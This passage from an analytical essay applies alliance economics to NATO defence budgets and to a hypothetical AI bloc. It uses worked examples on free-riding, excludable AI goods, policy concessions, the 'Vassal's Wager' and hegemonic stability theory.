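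A change in NATO's strategy is a plausible explanation for the change in members' budgets in the late 1960s. Until 1966 the alliance relied on the threat of a massive American nuclear response, which protected every member. In 1967 it adopted flexible response, a doctrine of meeting an attack with proportionate force, which required conventional armies. A member that neglected its army might now invite an attack on its own territory. But NATO has changed its doctrine only a few times, so other changes in the late 1960s could explain the budgets equally well.

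Sandler and Murdoch updated the test using fifteen members (eighteen in 1999). The correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share of it spent on defence was 0.31 in 1988, 0.05 in 1996 and 0.12 in 1999. None of these correlations was significant. Adding peacekeeping and foreign aid to defence spending hardly changed the result from 1994 to 1997, the years they checked.

Sandler and Murdoch also compared what members paid with what they gained. For each member, they averaged its shares of NATO's GDP, population and exposed borders, and treated the average as its share of the benefits. In 1990, for example, the Netherlands paid 1.47 percent of the alliance's defence spending and received 1.54 percent of the benefits, while France paid 8.45 percent and received 6.39 percent. A statistical test found no systematic difference between payments and benefits in any year of the 1990s.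 They take this as evidence that payments matched benefits, which seems to overstate the result a little. With only fifteen countries, the test could easily miss a real difference, and the average gives borders the same weight as GDP, though nobody knows whether governments value them equally.

### The recent spending targets

In 2000 Sandler and Murdoch expected the old pattern to return, because peacekeeping and advanced weapons would benefit every member but only the largest could afford to invest in them. They expected enlargement to make this worse, particularly if the Baltic states joined, assuming that new members would keep spending the same share of GDP as before.

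The Baltic states did join, and they now spend a larger share of GDP than any other member. According to Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026), the alliance's estimates for 2026 put Lithuania at 5.33 percent, Estonia at 5.1 and Latvia at 4.92, followed by Poland at 4.68 and Greece at 3.65. The United States is at 3.17 percent. Portugal, which is no longer fighting colonial wars, is at 2.1 percent, near the bottom of the list.

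These figures would be hard to explain if size alone mattered. Yet among the five largest economies, the larger ones still spend a larger share of GDP, as Olson and Zeckhauser would expect, with the United States ahead of Germany (2.69 percent), the United Kingdom (2.56), France (2.22) and Italy (2.1). Olson and Zeckhauser also said that a country on the enemy's border may value defence more highly, and they defined the "larger" member as whichever one values the good more. This accounts for Lithuania's spending, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If we infer how much a country values defence from how much it spends, no budget could count against the model.

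NATO's members agreed at The Hague in 2025 to spend 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core defence and 1.5 percent for related investments such as cybersecurity. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* notes that members will review the balance of spending in 2029. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that core spending by Europe and Canada rose nearly 20 percent in 2025. The Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025), as updated in April 2026, shows Norway passing the United States in spending per person. Early estimates showed every member meeting the old 2 percent target in 2025, but the July figures showed that Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic had missed it.

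The American share of NATO defense spending has fallen but is still disproportionate. Airforce Technology (2026), a trade publication, reports that the United States had 52 percent of the members' combined GDP in 2025 and did 60 percent of the spending. NATO's estimates for 2026, as reported in *Estimări NATO* (2026) by the Romanian agency Mediafax, are $850 billion for the United States and $634 billion for all other members, which would put the American share at about 57 percent. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) projects that Europe and Canada could overtake the United States by the end of the decade, but its author produced the forecast with ChatGPT, essentially by extending recent trends.

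Olson and Zeckhauser thought moral appeals would fail because small contributions reflect national interests, not bad manners. In the RAND version of their article, they warned that such appeals might breed nothing but division and resentment. The Hague target followed demands from President Trump, which appears to contradict them, but fear of Russia seems to explain more of the variation in members' spending than American pressure does. Trump pressed the whole alliance, yet the members nearest Russia have raised their spending far above the target while Belgium, Italy and Portugal are still at about 2 percent.

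Doubts about American protection may also affect how much the allies spend. *Reconsidering publicness in alliance defence expenditures* (2010) presents a model in which defence spending benefits all the allies only if they share interests and are committed to one another. Otherwise, each country's spending mainly benefits that country. An American missile protects Estonia only as long as Estonia's enemies believe that the United States would use it on Estonia's behalf. If that belief weakens, deterrence becomes more like an excludable good and the allies have to buy their own, even if the American arsenal stays the same size. The disputes over Greenland and Iran could have had this effect, but it can't be distinguished from the effect of fear of Russia in the spending figures, because both would be strongest in the same countries.

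### Which AI benefits a provider can withhold

The joint-product model suggests sorting an AI bloc's benefits by type before predicting who will pay for them. The table applies Sandler and Murdoch's categories to AI, which they did not discuss.

| Benefit | Can the provider withhold it? | Does one member's use leave less for others? | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents | No | No | Mostly the leader, and too little |
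| Deterrence of a common adversary | Not easily, if the promise is credible | No | Mostly the leader |
| Published safety research | No | No | Mostly the leader |
| Unpublished methods and model weights | Yes | No | Members that want them |
| Access to hosted models | Yes | Yes, when computing is short | Members that use them |
| Chips and computing | Yes | Yes | Members that use them |
| Revenue from selling AI services | Yes | Yes | Whoever expects to earn it |

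(Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run it.)

A single product can belong in more than one row. Sandler and Murdoch describe breakthroughs in military research as "nonrival, though excludable", meaning that one ally can use a discovery without using it up, but the inventor can still keep it secret. Model weights fit that description, but the computing that runs the model does not, because a chip serving B cannot serve C at the same moment. A leader that says it has no spare capacity may therefore be telling the truth, and its allies would have difficulty checking.

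Accident prevention also needs to be split into research and each member's own precautions. The Olson-Zeckhauser result assumes that one member's spending can substitute well for another's. That is roughly true of research, since a method A discovers will work in B's laboratories too. But if B guards its systems badly, thieves may steal a dangerous model from B however much A spends on its own security. NATO had a similar problem under flexible response, when a neglected army could become the weak point that drew an attack. This gives A, as leader, a reason to press its safety standards on junior members such as B, which may find it hard to tell whether A is worried about accidents or just wants its own rules adopted.

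The public part of the bloc's work also makes it an alliance. Olson and Zeckhauser see no reason to call an exchange of private goods an alliance, since enemies could find the same exchange useful. If the junior members get only models and chips and pay for what they use, they are close to being customers. The public-goods theory would then explain rather little about the bloc, and so would the version of hegemonic stability theory that Snidal examines, which also assumes that the good is public.

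### What exclusion does to free-riding and leverage

Sandler and Murdoch see excludable benefits as mostly good for an alliance. Members pay for what they get, so there is less free-riding for a central authority to correct, and the alliance can stay loosely organised. But NATO members mostly produced their excludable benefits for themselves. Greece, for example, bought its own tanks, which protected Greece. In an AI bloc, the leader's companies produce most of the excludable benefits, and the other members need them. Free-riding would still decline, but the leader would receive the payments and could refuse to sell.

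Sandler and Murdoch discuss the leader's leverage over its allies only once, when they consider who controls the launch button for nuclear weapons. Following Morrow, they note that the country with the button can extract some concessions from its allies, even though deterrence is otherwise a public good. Control over a model's servers gives the leader similar leverage, which it can use in peacetime, as foreign users of American models learned in June 2026.

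Suppose A, in the example bloc, still buys 12 units but can now shut the others out. Without access, B would pay 4 and get 4 units, instead of enjoying 12 free. B would therefore pay A up to 7.8 for access to all 12. C would pay up to 5.6 and D up to 4.1, which makes about 17.6 in all. A spent only 12, so it could, in principle, recover its whole cost and make a profit, whereas under the public-good model it carried everyone else.

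These are upper limits, and B, C and D can lower them by working together. If they pooled what each would have spent alone, they would have 8 units, and the most A could charge for access would fall from 17.6 to about 11.1. Olson and Zeckhauser proposed a union of the smaller members to give them a reason to contribute more, but it would not do that in the example bloc. Together, B, C and D would have 40 percent of the resources, which is less than four-fifths of A's 60 percent, so they would still contribute nothing toward a public good. The union would mainly help them bargain over excludable goods.

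Exclusion can also make a fair arrangement possible. B would reject a 20 percent share of the cost if it could have 12 units free. If its alternative is to act alone, the same share looks attractive, because B would pay 4 either way and would get 20 units instead of 4. But A can ask for much more than the fair share. Instead of money, it could ask for the kind of policy concessions that Olson and Zeckhauser describe in return for supplying models.

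Substitutes limit what A can ask. If B can download a free open-weight model worth 8 units to it, the most it would pay for access to A's 12 units drops from 7.8 to 1.9. B's own spending can have a similar effect, which a leader may not welcome. The National Interest describes two cases. In the early 1970s, the Nixon administration held back from seeking a much larger Japanese military role, although its stated doctrine was that allies should do more to defend themselves. Since the Cold War ended, American policymakers have repeatedly balked at a united European defence. An American government might come to feel the same way about a European frontier model, even one that strengthened the bloc and cost the United States nothing.

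## Estimating how much policy the junior members give up

If B adopts A's export controls to keep its access to A's models, the concession won't appear in any budget. To estimate what B gives up, we need to know how much B gains from the alliance, how much A gains from having B in it, and what B would have done anyway.

### Why unequal allies trade different things

Writers often conflate Morrow's autonomy-security model with an earlier one, from 1984, by the political scientist Michael Altfeld. *Putting Power on Paper* (Turney 2017) separates them. In Altfeld's model, every member gains security because the allies can fight together, but loses some autonomy because it has to respect the terms of the alliance. In Morrow's, the weaker ally gives up autonomy and the stronger one gains it.

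Morrow defines security as a state's ability to preserve the arrangements it likes, and autonomy as its ability to change those it dislikes. A small state with a hostile neighbour mainly wants to preserve what it has, starting with its borders. A great power can already defend its own borders, so it may care more about getting an airfield or diplomatic support to help it change something far away.

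Such an alliance should be fairly easy to form, because each side offers something it can spare. The great power already has the forces, and the small state's foreign policy achieves little by itself. Two equal states that both want security have a harder time forming an alliance, because each gains only what the other can contribute and both lose freedom of action.

Unequal alliances should also last longer than alliances between equals. As Miyaoka reports, Morrow reasons that the weaker ally contributes autonomy, and a change in the size of its army doesn't affect how much autonomy it can offer. Its protection comes mostly from the stronger ally, so its benefits don't change much either. When the allies are equals, a change in either side's strength forces them to renegotiate how they divide the benefits, and they may fail to agree.

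This seems to conflict with Morrow's prediction that a growing ally will demand more autonomy. The two claims are compatible if growth has to be large before it matters. A minor power that doubles its army is usually still a minor power, but one that approaches its protector's strength no longer needs to give up policy in return for protection. So a shift toward parity should end these alliances. If Morrow is right, an AI bloc whose leader pulls further ahead should be durable, and we shouldn't expect drift to correct itself by driving the junior members out.

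### How well the alliance record supports Morrow

Morrow tested his account on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, comparing how symmetric and asymmetric alliances formed and how long they lasted. The asymmetric ones lasted about three and a half years longer on average. Alliances were also more likely to end as their members approached parity. Turney notes that D. Scott Bennett's 1997 study supports the finding on duration, and that Leeds and Savun (2007) reached a similar conclusion about shifts in power. Morrow also expected more conflict between unequal allies, but Bearce, Flanagan and Floros found in 2006 that they did not fight each other more often, and that unequal pairs of states are if anything more peaceful.

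The finding on duration is weaker evidence for the exchange than it first appears. Morrow calls an alliance asymmetric when one ally gains security and the other gains autonomy, but researchers can observe the allies' power much more easily than their gains. Alliances between strong and weak states could last longer because the weak states would lose too much by leaving. That would still matter for an AI bloc, but it would not show that the weak states had given up policy in exchange for security.

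Gibler and Rider raised a different objection in 2004, which Turney also discusses. They found that unequal states with similar interests were more likely to ally than those with divergent interests. Similarity of interests had a larger effect than relative power, though power still had a significant effect in all their models. If allies mostly agree before they sign, much of what later looks like obedience may be existing agreement.

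Turney studied how allies write their treaties and found that almost half of all alliances are asymmetric, but that the share is about 62 percent among those with peacetime arrangements such as bases, military aid or joint organisations. Turney explains this by arguing that such arrangements bind the protector more closely to its ally and also give the protector more influence over the ally's policy. A junior member that asks for closer integration to get a firmer promise may therefore be giving up some control over its policy in the same clause.

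Miyaoka thinks Morrow's definition is too narrow for American alliances after the Second World War, because the United States has wanted both autonomy and security from its allies. A Senate resolution of 1948 required them to practise "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid". Japan provides bases, but also defence and logistics. The bases are hard to classify. They help the United States project power, but the Japanese government also values them as a tripwire, since an attack on Japan would probably involve American troops from the start. Counting every base as a concession would overstate what Japan has given up. An American data centre in an ally's territory could have the same double role.

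### A calculation with one issue

We can quantify the exchange with an invented formula, which neither Altfeld nor Morrow uses. Suppose A, the leader, and B, the junior member, disagree about one policy, p. A wants p to be 0 and B wants it to be 1. Each member's loss is the squared distance between p and the value it wants. Let S be B's gain from the alliance over its outside option, before counting any concession, and let V be what B's contribution is worth to A.

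B stays in the alliance if its loss is no greater than its gain, that is, if (1 − p)² ≤ S, so p must be at least 1 − √S. A keeps B in the alliance if p² ≤ V, so p can be at most √V. With S = 0.64 and V = 0.36, B will accept any policy of 0.2 or above and A will accept any policy of 0.6 or below, so they can agree on anything in between. B's concession, 1 − p, will then be between 0.4 and 0.8.

| Case | S | V | Policies both accept | B's concession |
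|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| B's contribution loses value | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| B faces a greater threat | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| B finds a good alternative | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.6 only | 0.4 |
| B finds a better alternative | 0.09 | 0.36 | None | The alliance ends |

In the earlier example of chip export controls, A wanted a level of 80 and B wanted 50. On that scale the starting range runs from 62 to 74. When B's contribution loses value, the range shrinks to between 71 and 74, so B has almost nothing left to negotiate.

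Drift can follow when S rises or V falls, but a fall in V, the value of what junior members supply, is the more serious warning sign because it can force the policy to move. Suppose the policy stands at 0.5. If B becomes more frightened and S rises to 0.81, B would accept 0.1. Both members still accept 0.5, so the policy need not change unless A realises it could ask for more. If V falls to 0.09 instead, A would rather do without B than accept 0.5. The policy must then move to 0.3 or below, or the alliance ends.

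Under the formula, B also loses little from its first small concessions. Moving from 1 to 0.9 adds only 0.01 to B's loss, while moving from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 0.15. A leader that asks for a little each year will probably meet little resistance for the first few years, and an observer who waits for protests will notice the drift late. This result depends on squaring the distance and would disappear if every step of the same size added equally to B's loss.

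We can also work backwards to estimate S. If B really wants export controls of 50 but stays in the bloc when they reach 75, it has accepted a loss of about 0.69, so S must be at least that large. This estimate is only as accurate as our knowledge of what B wants. The formula also leaves out bargaining over several issues at once, in which B could concede on chips in return for the safety standards it wants, and we can't use it to predict where in the range the two will settle.

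V includes trade as well as military and technical help. Benjamin Fordham's *Trade and asymmetric alliances* presents evidence that trade helps explain why strong states ally with weak ones that add little to their security, since an alliance can protect trade between them from outside interference. An ally that controls no chokepoint may still matter to an AI leader as a market for the leader's companies.

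### Abandonment and entrapment

So far we have assumed that each member knows what it will get. In practice, B must guess whether A will keep its promises. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes two fears that allies face, abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment means that an ally fails to meet its obligations. Entrapment, as *The Dilemma of Bilateral Asymmetric Alliances* uses the term, means that obligations to an ally draw a state into a conflict against its own interests. A state that supports its ally firmly is less likely to lose it, but the ally may then become more aggressive and draw the state into a conflict.

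In an AI bloc, abandonment could mean that A suspends B's access to models in a crisis. Entrapment could mean that B applies A's export controls and suffers the adversary's retaliation in a dispute it would have avoided. Fear of abandonment pushes B to concede, while fear of entrapment gives it a reason to refuse.

How much a state concedes depends partly on which ally needs the other more. Before the First World War, France tightened its alliance with Russia by increasing its own commitment, but strengthened its connection with Britain by getting a firmer commitment from the British. Snyder's explanation is that France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, while Britain needed France more than France needed Britain. He later examined 22 episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914 in *Alliance politics*. According to Turney, he argues there that the state that needs the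 alliance less has the stronger position. In the calculation above, that would put the settlement closer to the less dependent member's preferred end of the range.

Snyder also distinguishes direct dependence, which is needing an ally's help to defend oneself, from indirect dependence, which is needing to keep the ally out of an adversary's hands. During the Cold War, European members of NATO depended directly on the United States. The United States depended less on them, but it had a strategic interest in containing Soviet power. An ally that contributes nothing can therefore still have some value to its leader. Even if the United States could build all its own chips, it would not want China to control TSMC.

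Snyder argues that the conflict between the fear of abandonment and the fear of entrapment is weaker in a bipolar system than in a multipolar one, and that this was a major reason why disputes persisted in NATO in the early 1980s. The Europeans could refuse American requests without much fear that the United States would leave them to the Soviet Union. This is a reason to expect smaller concessions from junior members when two great powers dominate the competition, as the United States and China do in AI. But a leader can also punish a refusal without ending the alliance, for example by delaying access to a new model, and Snyder's argument applies less to that kind of penalty.

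A leader has some reason to keep its promises vague, since Snyder notes that a weak or ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. But an unreliable leader should get less in return. If B would gain 0.64 from the alliance but sees only a 50 percent chance that A will honour it, B's expected gain is 0.32 and it will reject any policy below about 0.43. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* points out that an unreliable ally may leave a state more vulnerable than no ally would, because states that count on an ally's forces often spend less on their own.

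Once a member has closed its own AI laboratory, though, the effect on bargaining can reverse. Its outside option is worse, so S is higher than when it joined, and the leader can ask for more. Allies seem to vary in whether they respond by giving way or by preparing to stand alone. According to the *Texas National Security Review*, President Nixon's Guam doctrine of 1969 led American allies in Asia to adopt different strategies, depending on how reliable they thought the United States was.

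The leader can also become entrapped. *The Dilemma of Bilateral Asymmetric Alliances*, a master's thesis, argues that a strong state is most susceptible when its ally's defeat would greatly change its security environment, or when losing the alliance would weaken it considerably and it is unlikely to find another powerful ally. Taiwan arguably meets both conditions because of its position in the chip supply chain. The position that makes Taiwan valuable to the United States could therefore make American leaders more eager to control what Taiwan does.

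### What allies have conceded

*The cost of security* (Johnson 2015) is the most direct test of the model. Johnson describes it as the first study of policy concessions across a large number of alliances. In his model, a threatened state bargains with a possible protector over what it must concede, and then faces a challenger. He tested it on the policy concessions promised in alliance treaties. States conceded more when they were unlikely to defeat their challengers alone, and also when the ally would greatly improve their chances of winning.

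Suppose two states each have a 20 percent chance of winning alone, but an ally would raise the first state's chance to 70 percent and the second's to only 25 percent. Johnson's result implies that the first will concede more, even though both are equally weak alone. For AI, this means that a junior member's backwardness is a poor measure of how much it will give up. We also need to ask how much access to the leader's models would strengthen its position.

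Johnson's evidence supports the formula's assumption about S but gives less support for the role of V. It also covers only concessions that states wrote into treaties. An AI bloc might have no treaty, and if a government quietly dropped a planned regulation to keep its access, there would be no clause to count.

Other studies look at allies' military spending. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021) found that alliances were associated with lower military spending when the United States also sent signals of support. This fits the idea that protection makes allies more dependent over time. But Allen, VanDusky-Allen and Flynn (2016), in *The Localized and Spatial Effects of US Troop Deployments*, found that NATO members increased their defence burden when American troops were stationed on their territory, while states without an American alliance tended to reduce theirs. The data ran from 1951 to 2003,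 and Allen and colleagues also modelled the deployments themselves, in case the United States sends troops to countries that would have spent more anyway.

The NATO finding fits poorly with the simplest version of Morrow's model, in which the junior ally supplies only autonomy. It fits better with Miyaoka's account of Japan, which spent more without conceding less. Miyaoka suggests that American officials keep bases partly because they worry they could not get them back. If a bloc's leader thinks the same way about data-sharing or export rules, it may refuse to reverse a concession even after the reason for it has gone.

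The amount a leader gives does not show how much policy the junior members concede. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) starts from the puzzle that states receiving more conditional military aid tended to cooperate less on security. Leaders may have to give the most to the allies that least want to help, so a member with generous access to AI models could be either obedient or reluctant.

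### How small allies get their way

"The Big Influence of Small Allies", Robert Keohane's 1971 article in *Foreign Policy*, describes the tactics that small allies used on the United States. It challenges the expectation that the strongest ally will decide everything. The political scientist David Baldwin treats Keohane's title as one example of a so-called paradox, along with the question of how Israel could have so much influence on American foreign policy. One explanation he considers is that strong states fail to convert their potential power into actual power.

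The calculation above suggests that A's military strength and wealth matter only through their effect on S and V. A small state that would gain little from the alliance, or that has something the leader badly needs, can therefore get a policy close to the one it wants and do much better than a large state with nothing special to offer.

But that covers only part of what small allies do. James's *Influencing the United States* updates Keohane's article, fifty years later, from the junior allies' perspective. It groups their tactics into bargaining, lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora), and political and institutional bonding. Bargaining uses the value of an ally's contribution, and bonding may raise that value by making the alliance harder to leave. Lobbying can change what the leader wants, which the formula treats as fixed. If B persuades A's legislators to prefer 0.2 instead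 of 0, and V stays at 0.36, A will accept any policy up to 0.8 instead of 0.6, even though B has become neither stronger nor less dependent.

Allied governments that want to influence American AI policy may therefore do better by lobbying Congress and American AI companies than by threatening to withhold something. Those companies, which probably have much more money than any local competitor in the allied countries, could also lobby allied governments and change what the junior members want.

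The form of the alliance also affects what small states can achieve. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2017) explains that they prefer multilateral organisations, which reduce the difference in power, make diplomacy cheaper and constrain large states. Victor Cha's work on American alliances in East Asia, which Turney summarises, describes the leader's side of the same choice. Cha argues that the United States made separate bilateral alliances there during the Cold War partly to control small allies that might have acted recklessly. If the leader of an AI bloc replaces joint negotiations with a series of bilateral deals, we should expect larger concessions even if no member's dependence has changed. (Whether a leader would obey a joint decision that went against it is a separate question.)

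### Telling a concession from a shared interest

Researchers often measure alignment by how often states vote together in the United Nations General Assembly. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Hegemony and International Alignment*, use these votes and conclude that hegemons induce alignment. They acknowledge that the votes cover only the period since the Second World War, concern a narrow set of issues and vary little over time.

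An ally may vote with the leader because it already agreed, because it is giving way, or because something the leader did led it to agree. Martinez Machain argues in *Exporting Influence* that American training of foreign military personnel can create affinity for the United States, which can produce more votes on its side. Such an ally makes no concession, since its own preference has changed, but someone worried about drift may object that the leader has still got its way, and more permanently than by pressure. It therefore seems best to record these cases separately and to look at whether the leader paid for the change.

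One way to separate the causes is to watch how allies vote when the leader changes position. Mosler and Potrafke (2020) examined Western allies' votes in the UN General Assembly from 1949 to 2019. The allies voted with the United States 7.2 percentage points less often under President Trump than under his predecessors, and the drop was largest on resolutions about the Middle East. Left-right differences between governments did not seem to explain it.

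The allies' dependence on American protection did not suddenly fall in 2017, so it is more likely that American positions moved and the allies did not fully follow. Allies who were only obeying should have moved with the leader, which suggests that a good part of their earlier agreement reflected shared interests. This evidence is weakened by the fact that General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the United States may not have thought them worth much pressure. But the votes were not entirely free of consequences, since an American law from the 1980s requires the State Department to report how countries vote on issues that matter to the United States.

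The same test should work better on AI policy, where the stakes are higher. Suppose A relaxes its chip controls from 80 to 60. If B adopted 75 only to please A, it should soon relax its controls too, particularly if its own companies want to sell. If B stays at 75, it probably now prefers that level itself. An observer should wait before drawing a conclusion, because B may have built an enforcement agency or passed a law that it cannot quickly undo.

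Timing can also help show whether B made a concession. If B adopts A's rules a week before A renews B's access to models, and similar states that don't depend on A leave their rules alone, a concession is the more likely explanation. If they all tighten their rules after the same cyberattack, shared fear is more likely. Neither pattern is conclusive, and a government that wants to look independent will usually give a domestic reason for the change.

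### The Vassal's Wager

In the extreme case, S is so large that the junior member will accept almost anything. If S reaches 1, B is no worse off inside the alliance than outside it, even under the leader's ideal policy. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that a race to artificial superintelligence could put many countries in roughly this position. Middle powers are unlikely to win such a race and mostly unable to stop it by themselves. One option, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with a superpower and hope that it wins.

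The same paper says that the patron must build superintelligence first, keep it under control and avoid an extremely destructive war with its rival. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the same group, adds that the patron must respect its allies' sovereignty once it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that nobody can challenge. Even if these four conditions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be only 41 percent.

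The wager can be reasonable for one country even at low odds, because that country would face much of the danger whether or not it joins. If a superintelligence escapes human control, it will harm countries inside and outside the alliance. S's choice therefore depends on how much better the winner would treat its allies than everyone else, and on how much an ally's help would improve the patron's chances. But if many countries join and their contributions speed up the race, they may together increase the risk of losing control, even though each had a sensible reason to join.

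The more serious problem is that the leader may not need to keep its side of the exchange. While the outcome is uncertain, B's chips, energy or political support may be valuable enough that V is 0.36, and A might promise a policy of 0.5. Suppose A then wins, partly with B's help, and V falls to 0.01 because A no longer needs B's contribution. A would now accept nothing above 0.1, so it would keep its promise of 0.5 only if it wanted to or if something outside the bargain compelled it to.

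A dominant power might also make demands beyond the original issue. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview with a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, raises the possibility that such a power would want a country's land, a military base or a resource. A country without economic leverage could do very little about it. The formula understates this danger because it assumes that the worst outcome for B is the leader's preferred policy on a single question.

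How soon V would fall is uncertain. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks superintelligence will probably come from American companies and could make the United States economically dominant, perhaps producing 99 percent of world GDP. But it also thinks the United States needs the middle powers' help to beat China, because it is unclear which country would develop superintelligence first or win the industrial expansion that followed. On this view, V is large now, when the middle powers can use it, and they should ask for something in return for helping the United States.

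The United Arab Emirates may be an example of what such bargaining can achieve. Chatham House says it gave up its hope of full technological independence and became the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre initiative. In exchange for capital, energy and a useful location, it got privileged access to American AI and a large investment in infrastructure. Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That may be fair today, but the wager is about what happens after the leader stops needing the partner's capital and energy, and we can infer little about that from a good bargain now.

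Junior members can also try to make the wager unnecessary by improving their outside option. *With or without you* (2025) observes that states seeking a great power's protection will trade some autonomy for it but still want to limit their dependence. Leicht thinks the middle powers should build frontier models together, while *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement among them to stop anyone from building superintelligence. If a joint project reduced S from 1 to 0.49, B would no longer accept any policy below 0.3. That would protect B only while A still wanted its help. If V had already fallen to 0.01, A and B would not both accept any policy, and B would need an alternative it could live with.

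## Judging whether the leader will provide, bargain or coerce

When A and B bargain, there is usually a range of policies both would accept, and where they settle depends partly on how A chooses to use its strength. A could supply what the bloc needs and ask for little, trade benefits for concessions, or force the others to comply. Hegemonic stability theory is the main body of work on that choice. American scholars developed it in the 1970s, when their country's overwhelming postwar power seemed to be declining, according to Cohen's *International Political Economy* (2008). They mostly studied trade and money, so their work needs some adapting to apply to AI.

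### Four accounts of a dominant state

The economist Charles Kindleberger began the debate in 1973 with a book on the Great Depression, in which he argued that a stable world economy needs one country to stabilise it. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (Eichengreen, 1987) lists what he thought that country must do: lend freely in a panic (as a lender of last resort), keep making long-term loans during a slump, and keep its market open to goods that producers cannot sell elsewhere. According to a 1973 Kirkus review of the book, Kindleberger thought that Britain had turned away from this role by the early 1930s and that the United States was unwilling to take it up.

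*The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988) describes how, in 1931, investors pulled their money out of one country after another. The Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The Bank for International Settlements tried to organise a rescue for Austria, but it had only just opened and was too small. The United States and France did not yet see the crisis as their responsibility. The United States had raised its tariffs in 1930, and more than forty countries had retaliated, so nobody was keeping a market open either.

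*Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) restates the political scientist Stephen Krasner's 1976 argument that a dominant state would want open trade because it raises the state's income, growth and political power without much upsetting its society. In this account, the state also has the means to entice or compel others to take part. Because it acts out of self-interest, it may bend the rules for a larger purpose. After the Second World War, for example, the United States let Western Europe and Japan keep some trade barriers because it wanted them to stay in its sphere of influence.

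Robert Gilpin put more weight on who benefits, arguing that dominant powers build international institutions that serve their own interests. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* (Lanoszka 2011), a conference draft, explains how this can happen even when the leader supplies public goods. The leader acts rather like a government, taxing weaker states to help pay for the goods and distributing the benefits in its own favour.

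Robert Keohane was more interested in what happens after the leader weakens. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) suggests that if conflict is normal in world politics, lasting cooperation most needs explaining. His 1984 book *After Hegemony* argues that a dominant state may create institutions that other states can keep using without it. Institutions make cooperation easier, for example by spelling out what counts as a violation, and states that expect to deal with one another for years have a reason to comply. His earlier book with Joseph Nye, summarised in *The lack of a Big Bully* (van Ham, 1992), went further, arguing that an institution can become largely independent of the state that founded it and may eventually work to that state's disadvantage. The founder will probably stay anyway, because its interests are now tied to those of the other members and it is too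 weak to build a replacement.

### Why a few members might manage without a hegemon

Snidal observed that the theory appealed to people because of its implications about who benefits. Those implications hold only for his benevolent version. A coercive leader may end up with most or all of the benefit, so showing that a leader would create order does not show that its allies would welcome it.

Both versions also assume a public good, so they don't apply to many trade and AI arrangements. Snidal thought that even where the good is public, a few states could often act together without a hegemon.

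In the example bloc, when resources shifted to 35, 30, 20 and 15 and every member decided alone, the total fell from 12 units to 7.2, which is roughly what Kindleberger would have feared. But if A and B choose the amount that is best for the two of them together, they buy 13 units.

| Situation | A pays | B pays | C and D pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dominant | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A in decline, no agreement | 6.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 7.2 |
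| A in decline, A and B agree | 9 | 4 | 0 | 13 |

With the agreement, the bloc gets slightly more than it did under A's dominance, A contributes less, and both A and B are better off than they would be without the agreement. In Snidal's models, a hegemon's decline can also improve both the total and its distribution.

B could still cheat. If it stopped paying while A kept paying 9, B's utility would rise from 22.6 to 23.6 that year. But if A then went back to deciding alone, B's utility would drop to 21.9 in every later year, and within two years B would have lost more than it gained. An agreement between a few members can therefore hold without a dominant state to enforce it, if the members can see who has paid and expect the bloc to last.

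*Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation* (Hovi and Rasch, 1986) accepts Snidal's conclusion but considers his defence ill-founded, and offers a different model to support it. *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plumper, 1997) adds that large states may all want a small group to supply the good and still disagree about which of them should belong to it. It describes the European Community and Japan as having this kind of dispute when American dominance declined. In the example, B would be happier still if C took its place in the group.

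### Whether a leader gains by exploiting its allies

John Conybeare argued in 1984 that free trade is not a public good, because a government can set a tariff or quota against one country and not another, and because countries are to some extent rivals for the benefits of trade. He also argued that hegemons may have the greatest incentive to exploit weaker nations. A large country buys so much that its tariff can force foreign sellers to lower their prices, and the tariff revenue can then exceed its consumers' losses.

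In a textbook example, A's demand for a good is 100 − p and the other members' supply is p, where p is the price. Free trade is then worth 1,250 a year to A and the same to the others combined. If A sets the tariff that suits it best, its annual gain from trade rises by about 417, to 1,667, while the others' gain falls by about 694, to 556.

Joanne Gowa accepted that a large country can profit from a tariff, but replied to Conybeare that a hegemon might hold back to protect its long-run reputation. If the others respond to A's tariff by refusing to trade with it the following year, A loses 1,250, three times what it gained. Counting only that one year of lost trade, A can expect to gain from the tariff if it thinks the chance of such a response is below one in three. Conybeare's argument is therefore stronger when the allies have no alternative to the leader, and Gowa's is stronger when they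 do and the leader still wants their business.

Hausken and Plumper take a position between the two. Governments can exclude a country from most economic arrangements, but monitoring it and enforcing the exclusion takes resources. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) include this in their model in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, where a good is effectively private if exclusion takes few resources and effectively public if it takes a great many. Excluding a country from an AI model on a company's servers takes almost no resources, which favours Conybeare's view. Excluding it from the safety that comes from preventing a disaster takes far more.

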